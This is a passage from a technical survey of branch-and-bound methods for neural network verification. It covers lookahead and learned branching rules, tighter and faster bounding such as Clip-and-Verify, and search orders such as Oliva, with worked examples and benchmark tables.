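Davis and colleagues added lookahead to BaBSR and pseudo-impact in Marabou, with a 30-minute limit per query. The NAP benchmark describes large input regions by the phases of selected neurons, and NN4Sys contains networks used in computer systems. The table gives the number of queries solved without and with lookahead.

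| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | Pseudo-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 / 47 | 19 / 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 / 80 | 82 / 94 |
| MNIST, four networks | 2,000 | 1,082 / 1,101 | 1,073 / 1,083 |

The headline figure of 57% more solved queries comes from the rise from 30 to 47, which is sensitive to one setting. Davis and colleagues varied a setting labelled depth, probably the number of levels at which lookahead runs, since its default is five. Marabou solved 47 NAP queries with a depth of five, but only 36 with four, six or eight. On the MNIST networks, lookahead added less than 2% to the number solved with BaBSR, and it slightly reduced the number solved on two of the eight combinations of network and rule.

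Lookahead has less room to improve α,β-CROWN, because filtered smart branching already uses trials. On six image classifiers, lookahead raised the number of properties proved by branch-and-bound from 411 to 413. Davis and colleagues report average speed-ups of 15 to 24% per network, but the average times in the same table give reductions of about 8 to 22%. The reported speed-ups may be averages over individual queries, or they may contain errors. Either way, the average time fell on every network. Limiting lookahead to the first round or the first ten rounds did not change the number of properties solved.

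### Fixing phases from trial splits

A trial split can also establish a fact that holds without the split. Suppose a verifier tries splitting on ReLU r and computes a lower bound on another neuron's pre-activation in each half. The two halves cover the whole subproblem, so the smaller bound holds throughout it. If that bound is zero or higher, the neuron is always active in the subproblem, and the verifier never has to split on it there.

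For example, suppose the output of the one-ReLU network used earlier to explain β-CROWN is the pre-activation z of a later neuron. CROWN with a lower slope of 0 or 1 gives z ≥ −0.25, so the neuron appears unstable. After a trial split on the ReLU, the lower bound on z is 0.25 in both halves, so the verifier can fix the neuron as active and undo the split.

Davis and colleagues use this in Marabou but leave it out of α,β-CROWN, on the grounds that it is "not sound" with α-CROWN, the version of CROWN that optimises the slopes. Their reason is that tighter limits on a pre-activation can lead to looser bounds later on. That can indeed happen. According to *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020), CROWN sets the lower slope of an unstable ReLU to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise. Take y = max(0, z) + 0.5:

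- With z between −2 and 1.9, the slope is 0 and the bound is y ≥ 0.5.
- If a trial split narrows the range to −1.8 to 1.9, the slope becomes 1 and the bound becomes y ≥ −1.3.

Both bounds are valid, though. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, so changing the slope can only affect tightness. The smaller of the two halves' valid lower bounds is also valid for both halves together. However, the theorem's guarantee that the new bound is at least as good as the old one does not hold. A verifier can restore this guarantee by keeping the higher of the old and new lower bounds, which is 0.5 in this example.

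α,β-CROWN could therefore fix phases in this way, but the gain is unknown because nobody has measured it in these experiments. In Marabou the benefit was uneven. Switching it off left the number of solved NAP queries at 47, and on NN4Sys it raised the average time from 115 to 148 seconds without changing the number solved.

### A graph network that imitates strong branching

Lu and Kumar moved the trials to a training phase. Their model is a *graph neural network*, which computes a list of numbers for each node of a graph by repeatedly updating the list with information from neighbouring nodes. The graph is the network under verification, with neurons as nodes and weights on the edges. Each neuron starts with its limits, its bias and its values in the LP and dual solutions.

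The model then passes information forward and backward through the layers. The forward pass is meant to capture how loose each relaxation is, and the backward pass how a split would affect later neurons. A small final network uses the result to score each neuron. The model can run on networks of different sizes because it uses the same parameters for all neurons of the same type.

To create training data, Lu and Kumar ran strong branching on a subset of the ReLUs at many points in the search, using properties based on 565 images. They grouped the splits by their improvement m and trained the model to rank better groups higher, since the exact order of similar splits hardly matters. As a safeguard during verification, BaBSR makes the next choice whenever a split yields too little improvement.

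On the Base network, the model cut the average number of branches on easy properties from 579 to 286 and the average time from 545 to 273 seconds. On hard properties, the time fell from 3,128 to 1,577 seconds. Without retraining, the model also roughly halved the number of branches on the Wide and Deep networks. However, Lu and Kumar had sorted the properties by how long BaBSR took to solve them, so the hard set contains queries on which BaBSR did badly. Another rule could do better on some of these by chance.

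The model later lost its advantage over hand-written rules. De Palma and colleagues retrained it for their own bounding method and found that filtered smart branching, a hand-written rule that needs no training, was faster on all three networks.

### Reinforcement learning from earlier queries

*Learning to Split* trains its rule for one family of queries, using *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards or penalties for its actions. An action chooses a ReLU and the phase to explore first. The program sees each ReLU's limits and its scores under existing rules, along with totals such as the depth of the tree. Once a subtree is complete, the penalty for the split at its top is

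(number of splits in the subtree)/(2^k − 1),

where k is the number of unfixed neurons before the split. If k is 10 and the subtree needed 31 splits, the penalty is 31/1,023, or 0.03.

This scaling makes large and small subtrees comparable, but it almost removes the penalty near the root. With 50 unfixed neurons, even a subtree with a million splits has a penalty of only about 10^−9. The program can therefore learn little from the penalty about the decisions near the root, which matter most. It first learns by imitating existing rules, and the tests used pseudo-impact for the first three splits.

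Maya Swisa and Guy Katz developed the method and tested it in Marabou on the ACAS Xu networks, with a one-hour limit per query. They trained it separately for the original safety properties and for robustness around random inputs. Unsolved queries count as one hour in the averages. Polarity is the rule of splitting first on ReLUs whose bounds are balanced around zero.

| Rule | Safety: solved of 170 | Safety: average time | Robustness: solved of 2,970 | Robustness: average time |
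|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule | 147 | 693 s | 2,848 | 328 s |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 2,826 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 2,794 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 2,407 | 750 s |

The gains over the best existing rules are small but appear on both sets. They came from faster iterations, which took less time on average than Polarity's. The learned rule needed about 5% more iterations than Polarity on both sets, although the abstract claims a substantial reduction. The best tools in the 2025 competition solved every ACAS Xu query, though on different hardware, so the safety set leaves room for improvement only because the solver is slow.

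### Splitting where the relaxation failed

When linear bound propagation fails to prove a property, it still produces a candidate counterexample. The lower bound is a linear function of the inputs, so it reaches its minimum over the input box at a corner x*. If the network violates the property at x*, the verifier has found a counterexample. Otherwise x* is a *spurious counterexample*, which violates the property only in the relaxation.

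*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* uses this point to choose the next split. Its verifier, DRG-BaB, runs the network on x*, reads off each pre-activation z*, and computes

score = |A| · (upper line at z* − max(0, z*)) if A < 0, and 0 otherwise,

where A is the coefficient of the neuron's output in the backward pass. This is nearly BaBSR's fallback score, which also multiplies a neuron's influence by its relaxation error and ignores neurons whose lower line is in use. BaBSR takes the largest possible error, at z = 0, while DRG-BaB takes the error at the point that blocked the proof.

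The paper illustrates the idea with two neurons of equal influence. The first has limits of −2 and 18 with z* = 8, and the second has limits of −4 and 4 with z* = 0. Their errors at x* are 1 and 2, so DRG-BaB splits the second neuron, even though the first has a wider range. BaBSR's fallback score would also select the second neuron, since the largest possible errors are 1.8 and 2. The two rules would select different neurons if the first neuron's lower limit were −3. Its largest possible error would then be 2.57, so the fallback score would select it, but its error at x* would be only 1.43, so DRG-BaB would still split the second.

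DRG-BaB ignores errors from the lower line because α,β-CROWN can reduce them by adjusting the slope α, while the upper line is fixed until the limits change. Counting both kinds of error raised the average number of branches from 578 to 43,855 on the Base queries that both versions solved.

The point at which the errors were measured had a less consistent effect. Using the centre of the box instead of x* raised the average number of branches from 8 to 11 on Deep and from 52,884 to 79,847 on Wide.

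The next table compares three rules inside α,β-CROWN. Each entry gives the average number of branches, the average time and the median time.

| Rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 63,474; 40.7 s; 3.9 s | 33,533; 25.2 s; 4.4 s | 1,699; 9.8 s; 8.1 s |
| DRG-BaB | 48,757; 29.4 s; 3.6 s | 52,884; 30.9 s; 3.0 s | 8; 7.1 s; 7.0 s |
| Filtered smart branching | 34,936; 26.1 s; 4.4 s | 19,768; 19.6 s; 3.4 s | 6; 10.3 s; 10.3 s |

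DRG-BaB had the lowest median time on all three networks, but on Wide a few hard queries raised its average time above BaBSR's. Its average time was also higher than BaBSR's on an MNIST network, where most queries needed no branching. Filtered smart branching had the smallest trees on every network.

### When a costlier choice repays itself

Suppose a cheap rule leads to a tree of N nodes, each of which takes time t. A costlier rule adds time c per node but reduces the tree to N′ nodes. It saves time if

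c/t < N/N′ − 1.

On the Base network in the last table, filtered smart branching had 45% fewer branches than BaBSR, so it could spend up to 82% more time on each branch without taking longer overall. It spent about 17% more. On Wide, it could spend up to 70% more and spent about 32% more. These figures are rough because the times include work done before the search. On Deep, the median query needed at most one branch with any of the three rules, so most queries had little search time to save.

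Restricting trials to the top of the tree keeps c from growing with the tree. The top five levels contain at most 31 decisions, which limits lookahead in Marabou to 1,860 rounds of bound propagation. A hard NN4Sys query took 538 seconds without lookahead and 66 seconds with it, including 7 seconds for the lookahead. Lookahead slowed an easy NAP query from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds and accounted for almost all of that time.

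These decisions are difficult because the verifier must make them before it is clear whether the query is hard. It could run a rule that is quick to compute for a few seconds, then restart with lookahead if the query is still unsolved, which would lose only those few seconds on hard queries.

A learned rule requires training before the first query. Each agent in *Learning to Split* took about two hours to train. Compared with Polarity, it then saved 79 seconds per safety query and 21 seconds per robustness query, so the time saved matched the training time after about 92 safety queries or 351 robustness queries. The total time saved was almost twice the training time over the 170 safety queries, and more than eight times the training time over the 2,970 robustness queries.

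## Clip-and-Verify and its predecessors: tight bounds against fast bounds

A better branching rule saves time if it shrinks the tree by a larger factor than it slows down each node. The same is true of a better bound, but bounds also differ in how many of them a processor can compute at once. The running time is roughly

total time = N · t / p,

where N is the number of subproblems, t is the time it takes to bound one of them, and p is the number that the verifier bounds in parallel.

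Suppose an LP-based verifier needs 1,000 subproblems and takes 2 seconds for each, one at a time, so it finishes in 2,000 seconds. A looser bound takes only 0.1 seconds per subproblem but leads to 100,000 subproblems, so on one processor core the search takes 10,000 seconds, five times as long as with the LP. If a graphics processor (GPU) can bound 400 subproblems together in the same 0.1 seconds, searching the same tree takes 25 seconds, which is 80 times faster than the LP-based verifier.

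A tighter GPU bound might take 0.3 seconds per batch and cut the tree to 20,000 subproblems. With 400 subproblems in each batch, the search takes 15 seconds. But if the tighter bound needs so much memory that only 150 fit, the search takes 40 seconds and the looser bound is faster again.

### Time per node on ACAS Xu

In 2020, Bunel and colleagues measured the average time per node on 20 of the ACAS Xu queries. The last column of the table shows how many nodes each verifier could explore within the two-hour limit at that rate.

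| Verifier | Time per node | Nodes in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | 1.81 s | about 4,000 |
| Reluplex | 0.30 s | 24,000 |
| MIPplanet | 0.017 s | about 424,000 |
| Planet | 0.0015 s | 4.8 million |

Planet explores about 1,200 nodes in the time BaBSB takes for one, and BaBSB can explore only about 2,000 nodes in an hour. BaBSB still solved the most queries. Its LPs made each node slow but left far fewer nodes to explore. The simpler BaB skips the ten trial bounds that BaBSB computes before each split and still took 2.11 seconds per node, so most of the time per node must go into the LPs.

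These times don't isolate the effect of the bound, because the verifiers also differ in programming language and LP solver.

On MNIST, however, reluBaB solved none of the easy properties, even though it had the tightest bounds of the ReLU-splitting methods. If every LP for the smaller network took as long as the final one, a single node would take about seven minutes. The true figure is lower because LPs for the early layers are smaller, but reluBaB may still have run out of time at or near the root. Planet and Reluplex did no better, although they process nodes much faster.

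Bunel and colleagues concluded that when computing power is limited, a good branching rule may help more than a tighter relaxation. They also suggested that GPUs might make tight intermediate bounds practical to compute.

### Optimised slopes and GPU batches

The verifier in *Fast and Complete* used the GPU mainly for speed. It replaced the LP at almost every node with α-CROWN (CROWN with optimised slopes) and bounded up to 400 subproblems at once on the Base network and up to 200 on Wide and Deep. It used the LP solver only when splitting stopped helping or the list of open subproblems reached 12,000.

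The next table compares it with an LP-based verifier. Both use BaBSR's rule to choose which ReLU to split, so they differ mainly in the bound and the hardware. Each entry gives average time and average number of branches.

| Queries | LP at every node | *Fast and Complete* |
|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522.5 s; 585 | 11.9 s; 2,589 |
| Base, medium | 1,335 s; 1,471 | 42.0 s; 9,233 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 s; 1,843 | 634 s; 96,755 |
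| Wide | 3,326 s; 455 | 375 s; 53,481 |
| Deep | 2,855 s; 365 | 81.6 s; 1,439 |

On the easy Base queries, the new verifier needed 4.4 times as many branches but processed about 195 times as many per second, which made it 44 times faster overall. The branch counts in the last three rows are harder to compare because the LP verifier timed out on 35 to 54% of those queries.

A competing GPU verifier based on Lagrangian decomposition needed only 1,371 branches on the easy Base queries but took 15.7 seconds. Its bounding method typically needs hundreds of iterations per subproblem, so the smaller tree did not save time.

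As with β-CROWN, better intermediate bounds can make the result tighter than an LP's. Take the function used earlier to explain β-CROWN,

z = max(0, x) − 0.5x + 0.25, for x between −1 and 1,

and let z feed a second ReLU in a network with the output y = z − max(0, z) + 0.1. Since z is never below 0.25, the second ReLU is always active and y is always 0.1.

With a slope of 0 or 1 for the first ReLU, CROWN's limits on z are −0.25 and 0.75, so the second ReLU appears unstable. An LP with these limits allows max(0, z) to be 0.375 when z is 0.25, and gives a lower bound of −0.025 on y. With a slope of 0.5, CROWN raises the lower limit on z to 0.25. The second ReLU is then stable, and the bound on y is exactly 0.1.

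An LP solver can't make this improvement, because treating the limits as variables would make the problem nonlinear. *Fast and Complete* plots the effect over 200 gradient steps. The first LP bound was much tighter than CROWN's, but the optimised bound quickly overtook it. A new LP built from the improved limits gave a bound only slightly tighter than the optimised one.

### Constraints that link several neurons

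Even with the best slopes and limits, the verifier still relaxes each ReLU separately. In the earlier example of correlated neurons, h1 and h2 both compute max(0, z), and the output is y = h1 − h2 + 1. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −1.5, although y is always 1.

The inequality h2 − h1 ≤ 0 holds for every input, so adding any nonnegative multiple of its left-hand side to y gives a valid lower bound:

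y ≥ h1 − h2 + 1 + γ(h2 − h1), with γ ≥ 0.

With γ = 1, the bound is exactly 1, and the verifier needs no split.

GCP-CROWN uses cutting planes in this way, with a multiplier for each plane. MN-BaB adds multi-neuron constraints to branch-and-bound. Each constraint is an inequality on the pre-activations and outputs of several ReLUs.

Zhou and colleagues report results for both on oval22, a set of 30 competition queries about image classifiers. β-CROWN proved 20 properties, averaging 30,950 subproblems and 29 seconds. GCP-CROWN, using cuts from the MILP solver CPLEX, proved 25, averaging 16,615 subproblems and 64 seconds. The averages cover only the properties that each method proved, and GCP-CROWN's five extra ones were probably hard, so the cuts may not account for all the extra time. In the 2022 competition, MN-BaB proved 19, averaging 137 seconds on different hardware.

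Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, reduce this computation by linking only two or three neurons at a time. Their method works as follows:

1. Score the unstable neurons with a rule adapted from a branching heuristic, and take the best two or three from the layer with the highest total score.
2. Form weighted sums of h − sz for these neurons, where s is the slope of a line in the neuron's relaxation and each weight is −1, 0 or 1. With at least two nonzero weights, there are 4 such sums for two neurons and 20 for three.
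3. Compute an upper limit on each sum for every combination of the neurons' phases, and keep the loosest. One of the combinations must apply, so this limit is always valid.
4. Add these constraints to LPs that tighten the limits of neurons throughout the network.

In their worked example, ordinary bounds place the output between −0.15 and 40.1, so they cannot rule out a negative output. Eight constraints on two neurons raise the lower bound to 0.1 and prove the property. Linking all the unstable neurons within each layer takes 12 constraints and gives the same lower bound.

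Shmuel and Katz tested the method in Marabou, which used it only at the root and ordinary bound propagation after that. They also built a version that links nearly all the neurons. Each table entry gives the number of queries solved within 235 minutes and the average time for those queries. The networks in the first two rows use leaky ReLUs, which output a small multiple of z instead of 0 when z is negative.

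| Network | Queries | Ordinary bounds | A few neurons linked | Nearly all linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97; 129 s | 100; 67 s | 40; 5,003 s |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33; 501 s | 98; 294 s | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10; 46 s | 29; 54 s | 36; 6,485 s |
| All six networks | 344 | 202; 751 s | 301; 619 s | 94; 4,622 s |

Linking a few neurons solved 49% more queries than ordinary bounds. Linking nearly all of them usually took too long, but it solved every query on the network with bilinear and softmax functions. Marabou was faster with ordinary bounds on many easy queries because the extra work at the root was unnecessary.

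### Why intermediate bounds stay fixed after the root

GPU verifiers usually keep the intermediate bounds from the root. A network may have thousands of hidden neurons but only a few outputs to verify, so computing new bounds for every neuron takes far longer than computing a new bound on the output. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where 800 to 1,600 neurons are unstable. Repeating bound propagation for all its layers can take 10 seconds per subproblem.

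Clip-and-Verify instead reuses results from the root. Bound propagation has already produced two linear functions of the inputs for each unstable neuron, one below its pre-activation and one above. Both remain valid on any part of the input box. When a subproblem excludes some inputs, the verifier can minimise the lower function and maximise the upper one over the remaining inputs to get new limits on the pre-activation. For the same network, recalculating the limits from a smaller box takes 0.3 seconds.

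The search already supplies linear constraints that exclude inputs:

- If a ReLU split makes a neuron active, then z ≥ 0, so the linear function above z must also be at least zero. If the split makes it inactive, the function below z must be at most zero. This works for neurons in any layer.
- During input splitting, the lower bound g·x + d on the output may be positive on part of the box even though its minimum is negative. The property holds on that part, so any counterexample must satisfy g·x + d ≤ 0.

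After an input split, both halves inherit their parent's constraint. Applying it after the split rather than before lets the verifier shrink each half separately.

### Relaxed clipping

The faster of the two algorithms, *relaxed clipping*, shrinks the input box. Let the constraint be a·x + c ≤ 0, on a box with centre m and half-widths r. To find the largest possible x_i when a_i is positive, set every other input to the value that makes its term a_j x_j smallest. This gives

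x_i ≤ (−c − Σ(a_j m_j − |a_j|r_j))/a_i,

where the sum covers all inputs except i. If a_i is negative, the same expression is a lower limit. The verifier keeps the old limit if it is tighter. For one constraint, the result is the smallest box that contains all the remaining inputs. With several constraints, the verifier can apply each one to the original box in parallel and keep the tightest limits.

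Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with x1 between −1 and 2, x2 between −2 and 1, and

z1 = x1 − 7x2 + 6, z2 = 5x1 − x2 − 7, f = max(0, z1) − max(0, z2).

The query is whether f can be negative. f is −1 at the corner (2, 1), but z1 is positive there, and the example concerns the other half of a ReLU split, where z1 ≤ 0.

At the root, z1 lies between −2 and 22 and z2 between −13 and 5, so both ReLUs are unstable. The split adds the constraint x1 − 7x2 + 6 ≤ 0. Since x2 is at most 1, x1 can be at most 7 − 6 = 1. Since x1 is at least −1, x2 must be at least 5/7. The new box has about 6% of the old area.

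On this box, the upper bound on z2 is 5 − 5/7 − 7, or about −2.71, so the second ReLU is also inactive and f is zero throughout the subproblem. The original calculation gives a lower bound of −2 only because it fixes the first ReLU's lower slope at 1 and does not apply z1 ≤ 0 to that ReLU directly. A slope of 0 would give the exact bound.

Relaxed clipping doesn't always shrink the input box. In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, the constraint x1 + x2 ≥ 0 does not narrow the range of either input. With many inputs, one constraint is even less likely to narrow the range of any single input.

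### Complete clipping

*Complete clipping* keeps the exact shape of the remaining region and tightens each neuron's limits directly. For a lower limit, it minimises a stored linear function a·x + c over the box, subject to a constraint g·x + h ≤ 0. As in β-CROWN, a multiplier β ≥ 0 moves the constraint into the objective, which gives the lower bound

D(β) = (a + βg)·m − Σ|a_i + βg_i|r_i + c + βh.

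D is concave, as in β-CROWN, and piecewise linear. Its slope changes only at the *breakpoints* β = −a_i/g_i, where a_i + βg_i is zero. The verifier sorts the breakpoints and finds where the slope stops being positive, which gives the exact optimum without gradient steps, in time proportional to n log n for n inputs. The same procedure solves the fractional knapsack problem by filling a bag with divisible goods in order of value per unit of weight. Zhou and colleagues credit an anonymous reviewer with noticing the connection.

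In the two-input example, the verifier maximizes z2 subject to x1 − 7x2 + 6 ≤ 0 by searching for the β that gives the lowest upper bound. The breakpoints are at β = 1/7 and β = 5.

| β | Function to maximise over the box | Upper limit on z2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5x1 − x2 − 7 | 5 |
| 1/7 | (34/7)x1 − 55/7 | 13/7 |
| 5 | 34x2 − 37 | −3 |
| 6 | −x1 + 41x2 − 43 | −1 |

The limit falls until β = 5 and then rises, so the tightest limit is −3, slightly below the −2.71 from relaxed clipping. It equals the true maximum, which is reached at (1, 1).

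With several constraints, complete clipping adjusts one multiplier at a time. A single pass may miss the optimum, and its result depends on the order of the constraints. Zhou and colleagues start with the constraints closest to the centre of the box. On one hard ACAS Xu query, this order further improved about 4% of the bounds that clipping had already tightened, usually by a tiny amount.

Clip-and-Verify uses the same query to compare complete clipping with Gurobi. Clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round of bounding, with an average error of 0.00085. Gurobi, limited to ten simplex iterations, took 2.47 seconds, with an average error of 0.0007. Even when limited to one iteration, it took 2.08 seconds, because most of the time went into preparing the LP. The results table labels these as times per call, but they probably cover whole batches, since 30 million calls at 2.47 seconds each would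 take more than two years of computing. If so, much of the 880-fold speed-up comes from solving many small problems at once on the GPU.

### When fewer subproblems take longer

Zhou and colleagues tested both algorithms on three competition benchmarks that use input splits. The relaxed version in the table applies the constraints after each cut, and the complete version uses both algorithms. Each entry gives the total number of subproblems and total time for the properties proved.

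| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability | 142.3 million; 115 s | 66.4 million; 98 s | 5.3 million; 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million; 281 s | 2.6 million; 150 s | 1.5 million; 169 s |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million; 1,581 s | 2.3 million; 1,166 s | 2.1 million; 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always gave the smallest tree, but it was the fastest method on only one benchmark. On NN4Sys, it explored 7% fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping but took 2.6 times as long on each, so it was slower than even no clipping. On ACAS Xu, it explored 40% fewer subproblems but took 87% longer on each, more than the 67% at which the two methods would have tied. On the stability benchmark, the number of subproblems fell by a factor of 12.4 and the time for each rose by a factor of 10.7, so total time fell slightly.

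The largest reduction, 96% compared with no clipping, therefore saved only 27% of the time. That is less than Kaulen and colleagues reported for such proofs.

The averages also don't show how results differ between easy and hard queries. Most ACAS Xu queries took 1.10 seconds with complete clipping and 1.03 with the other methods. Without clipping, the verifier timed out on one hard query, but it finished in 7.7 seconds with relaxed clipping and 6.9 with complete clipping.

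Clipping has a clearer benefit on much harder stability proofs for a simulated drone. Without clipping, the verifier could not finish within three days. It finished one proof in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. For a larger region of states, it succeeded only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

On image classifiers, the verifier splits ReLUs and uses complete clipping for selected neurons. The next table compares it with β-CROWN alone. Each entry gives the share of properties proved, then the average number of subproblems and average time for those properties.

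| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 66.7%; 30,950; 29.4 s | 73.3%; 20,191; 28.2 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5%; 1,536; 8.2 s | 63.0%; 153; 6.6 s |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5%; 831; 8.7 s | 70.0%; 188; 9.5 s |
| Vision transformer | 59.0%; 150; 22.0 s | 61.0%; 85; 10.8 s |

On TinyImageNet, the average time rose although the number of subproblems fell by 77%. Some of the increase may come from the additional properties, which β-CROWN had failed to prove.

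Clipping and cutting planes can also work together. On CIFAR-100, clipping alone proved 126 properties, BICCOS, which learns cuts from finished subproblems, proved 121, and the combination proved 131. On oval22, clipping proved 22, BICCOS proved 25, and the combination proved 27.

### How many neurons to clip

The verifier can limit complete clipping to the most important neurons in each layer, ranked by BaBSR's fallback score. Including more neurons tightens the bounds. Zhou and colleagues varied the number of neurons on two benchmarks. Their averages appear to include unsolved queries, which would explain why they are higher than those in the previous table.

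| Neurons clipped per layer | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 726 subproblems; 26.1 s | 388 subproblems; 16.2 s |
| 20 | 640 subproblems; 24.3 s | 342 subproblems; 15.1 s |
| All | 521 subproblems; 36.5 s | 278 subproblems; 22.7 s |

Clipping 20 neurons was fastest on both, even though clipping every neuron gave the smallest trees. The choice of neurons also mattered. With 20 random neurons per layer on CIFAR-100, the average time was 29.1 seconds.

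On a smaller CIFAR-10 classifier, clipping saved no time. Without it, the verifier proved 84 properties in an average of 4.20 seconds. With 20 neurons clipped per layer, it proved 86 in 4.24 seconds, and with all neurons clipped, it proved 85 in 8.23 seconds. On the stability benchmark, however, each increase in the share of neurons clipped reduced the total time, from 13.4 seconds with none to 7.7 with all.

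Memory can also limit complete clipping, which needs space proportional to the product of the number of subproblems in the batch, the number of neurons in the widest layer, and the number of constraints. On a wide network with many splits, the verifier may therefore have to reduce the batch size, which lowers p while the extra calculations raise t.

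## Oliva, NeuralSAT and BICCOS: search order and pruning

If the branching heuristic and the bound depend only on the subproblem itself, they determine which subproblems a verifier has to examine to complete a proof. The search order then affects when the verifier examines each subproblem but not how many it examines, as with the star-set enumeration described earlier. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) make this point about β-CROWN, whose branches share no information, in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*.

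Search order matters more in integer programming than in verification, because a good solution found early lets the solver prune more of the remaining tree. A verifier's pruning threshold is zero from the start, so search order cannot improve it.

Search order matters mainly in two cases. If the property fails, the search ends at the first counterexample, so a verifier that happens to explore a branch containing one early can skip most of the tree. Order also matters if the verifier uses results from one branch to prune another.

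### Three orders on one tree

Depth-first search splits the newest open subproblem, breadth-first search splits the oldest, and lowest-bound-first search splits the one with the lowest lower bound. For example, a root with a lower bound of −3 might have two halves, A (−1.2) and B (−2.5). Splitting A gives A1 (−0.6) and A2 (−0.4), and splitting B gives B1 (−0.8) and B2 (−2.1). One half of B2 contains a counterexample, which the verifier finds as soon as it bounds that half. The verifier can prune all the other subproblems at that level.

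| Order | Splits needed, one at a time | Most subproblems open at once | Rounds with two splits at once | Rounds with four splits at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first, A before B and 1 before 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Depth-first, B before A and 2 before 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth-first | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Lowest bound first | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If there were no counterexample, every order would take seven splits.

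The difference in memory grows quickly with depth. If the verifier can't prune anything above level 20, depth-first search has at most 21 subproblems open at once, and breadth-first search has more than a million. Large batches reduce the differences in time, because the processor handles subproblems that a strict order would leave until later. Large batches also make depth-first search keep more subproblems open.

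Lowest-bound-first search does well here because the lowest bounds lead to the counterexample. But a low bound can also come from a loose relaxation. If the counterexample were in one half of A2 instead, this order would reach it only on the seventh split, while depth-first search starting from the A side would reach it on the fourth.

### Stopping at a real counterexample

A verifier can report a counterexample long before it has fixed every ReLU, by running the real network on the input that minimizes the relaxation.

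The two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows why this test may fail at first. Its output is y = −a − b, with a = max(0, s), b = max(0, −s) and s = x1 + x2. Suppose the property is y > −3, which is false. The triangle relaxation reaches its lower bound of −4 at every input, so the solver could return (0, 0), where the real output is 0 and the test finds no counterexample, instead of (2, 2), where the real output is −4. Once the verifier has fixed a as active and used s ≥ 0 to make b inactive, y equals −s. The minimum is then at (2, 2) alone, so the test succeeds.

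Not every description of branch-and-bound includes this test. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a basic algorithm that reports a violation only when every ReLU has a fixed phase. A search on a network with thousands of ReLUs will rarely get that far.

Many tools also look for counterexamples before they start branching. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) describes how NeuralSAT tries a random attack and then a gradient-based one. A clever search order then helps less, because the only counterexamples left to find are those the attacks missed.

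### Oliva: ranking subproblems by suspicion

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* presents Oliva, which first explores the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. An undecided subproblem with lower bound p gets the score

λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min,

where depth is the number of ReLUs fixed so far, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p_min is the lowest bound, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A very negative p suggests that the true output may be negative too. Depth counts because each split removes some relaxation error, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is less likely to be a false alarm.

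With λ = 0, this is lowest-bound-first search, and with λ = 1 it always takes the deepest subproblem. Oliva uses λ = 0.5, but on large networks its order is still close to lowest-bound-first because each level of depth adds little to the score. On the Wide network, which has 6,244 ReLUs, one extra level raises the score by only 0.00008, the same effect as a change in p of 0.016% of p_min. In a test on 25 queries, the average speed-up ranged from 3.39 to 4.69 for different values of λ and was highest at 0.5. With so few queries, some of this variation may be chance.

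The greedy variant always splits the subproblem with the highest score. To find it, Oliva stores the highest score in each subtree and, starting from the root, repeatedly moves to the child with the higher stored score.

The other variant borrows from *simulated annealing*, an optimisation method that accepts some poor choices early on to avoid getting stuck. At each step down the tree, it computes

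exp(−(difference between the children's scores)/T).

It picks one of the two children at random with this probability, and otherwise takes the better one. The temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 1% per iteration. For a score difference of 0.2, the chance of taking the worse child is about 41% at first, 29% after 100 iterations and under 1% after 300.

Oliva's developers compared both variants with a first-in-first-out search that used the same bounds and branching heuristic, so only the search order differed. The table gives the number of queries solved within 1,000 seconds.

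| Network | Queries | First-in-first-out | Greedy | Annealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 67 | 53 |
| Base | 173 | 42 | 154 | 159 |
| Deep | 143 | 33 | 92 | 87 |
| Wide | 196 | 40 | 131 | 112 |

Almost all of the additional queries must have counterexamples, because a new order cannot shorten a proof. The running times support this, since Oliva and the baseline took about the same time on queries with a proof. On queries where both methods found a counterexample, the greedy variant's median speed-up was about 2.5 times on Base and 3 times on Deep. The new order can also slow the search. One query on the four-layer MNIST network took the greedy variant about 50 times as long as the baseline.

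It is less clear how much Oliva would add to a verifier that starts with a strong attack. The paper mentions an attack before the search only for NeuralSAT, and a gradient-based attack might have taken only seconds to find many of the counterexamples that Oliva found.

Ren and colleagues later ran Oliva and α,β-CROWN on 500 queries about the same five kinds of network. Oliva found 44 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 7, but Oliva proved 284 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 364. The difference in the number of proofs must come from something other than search order, such as the bounds.

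### Monte Carlo search

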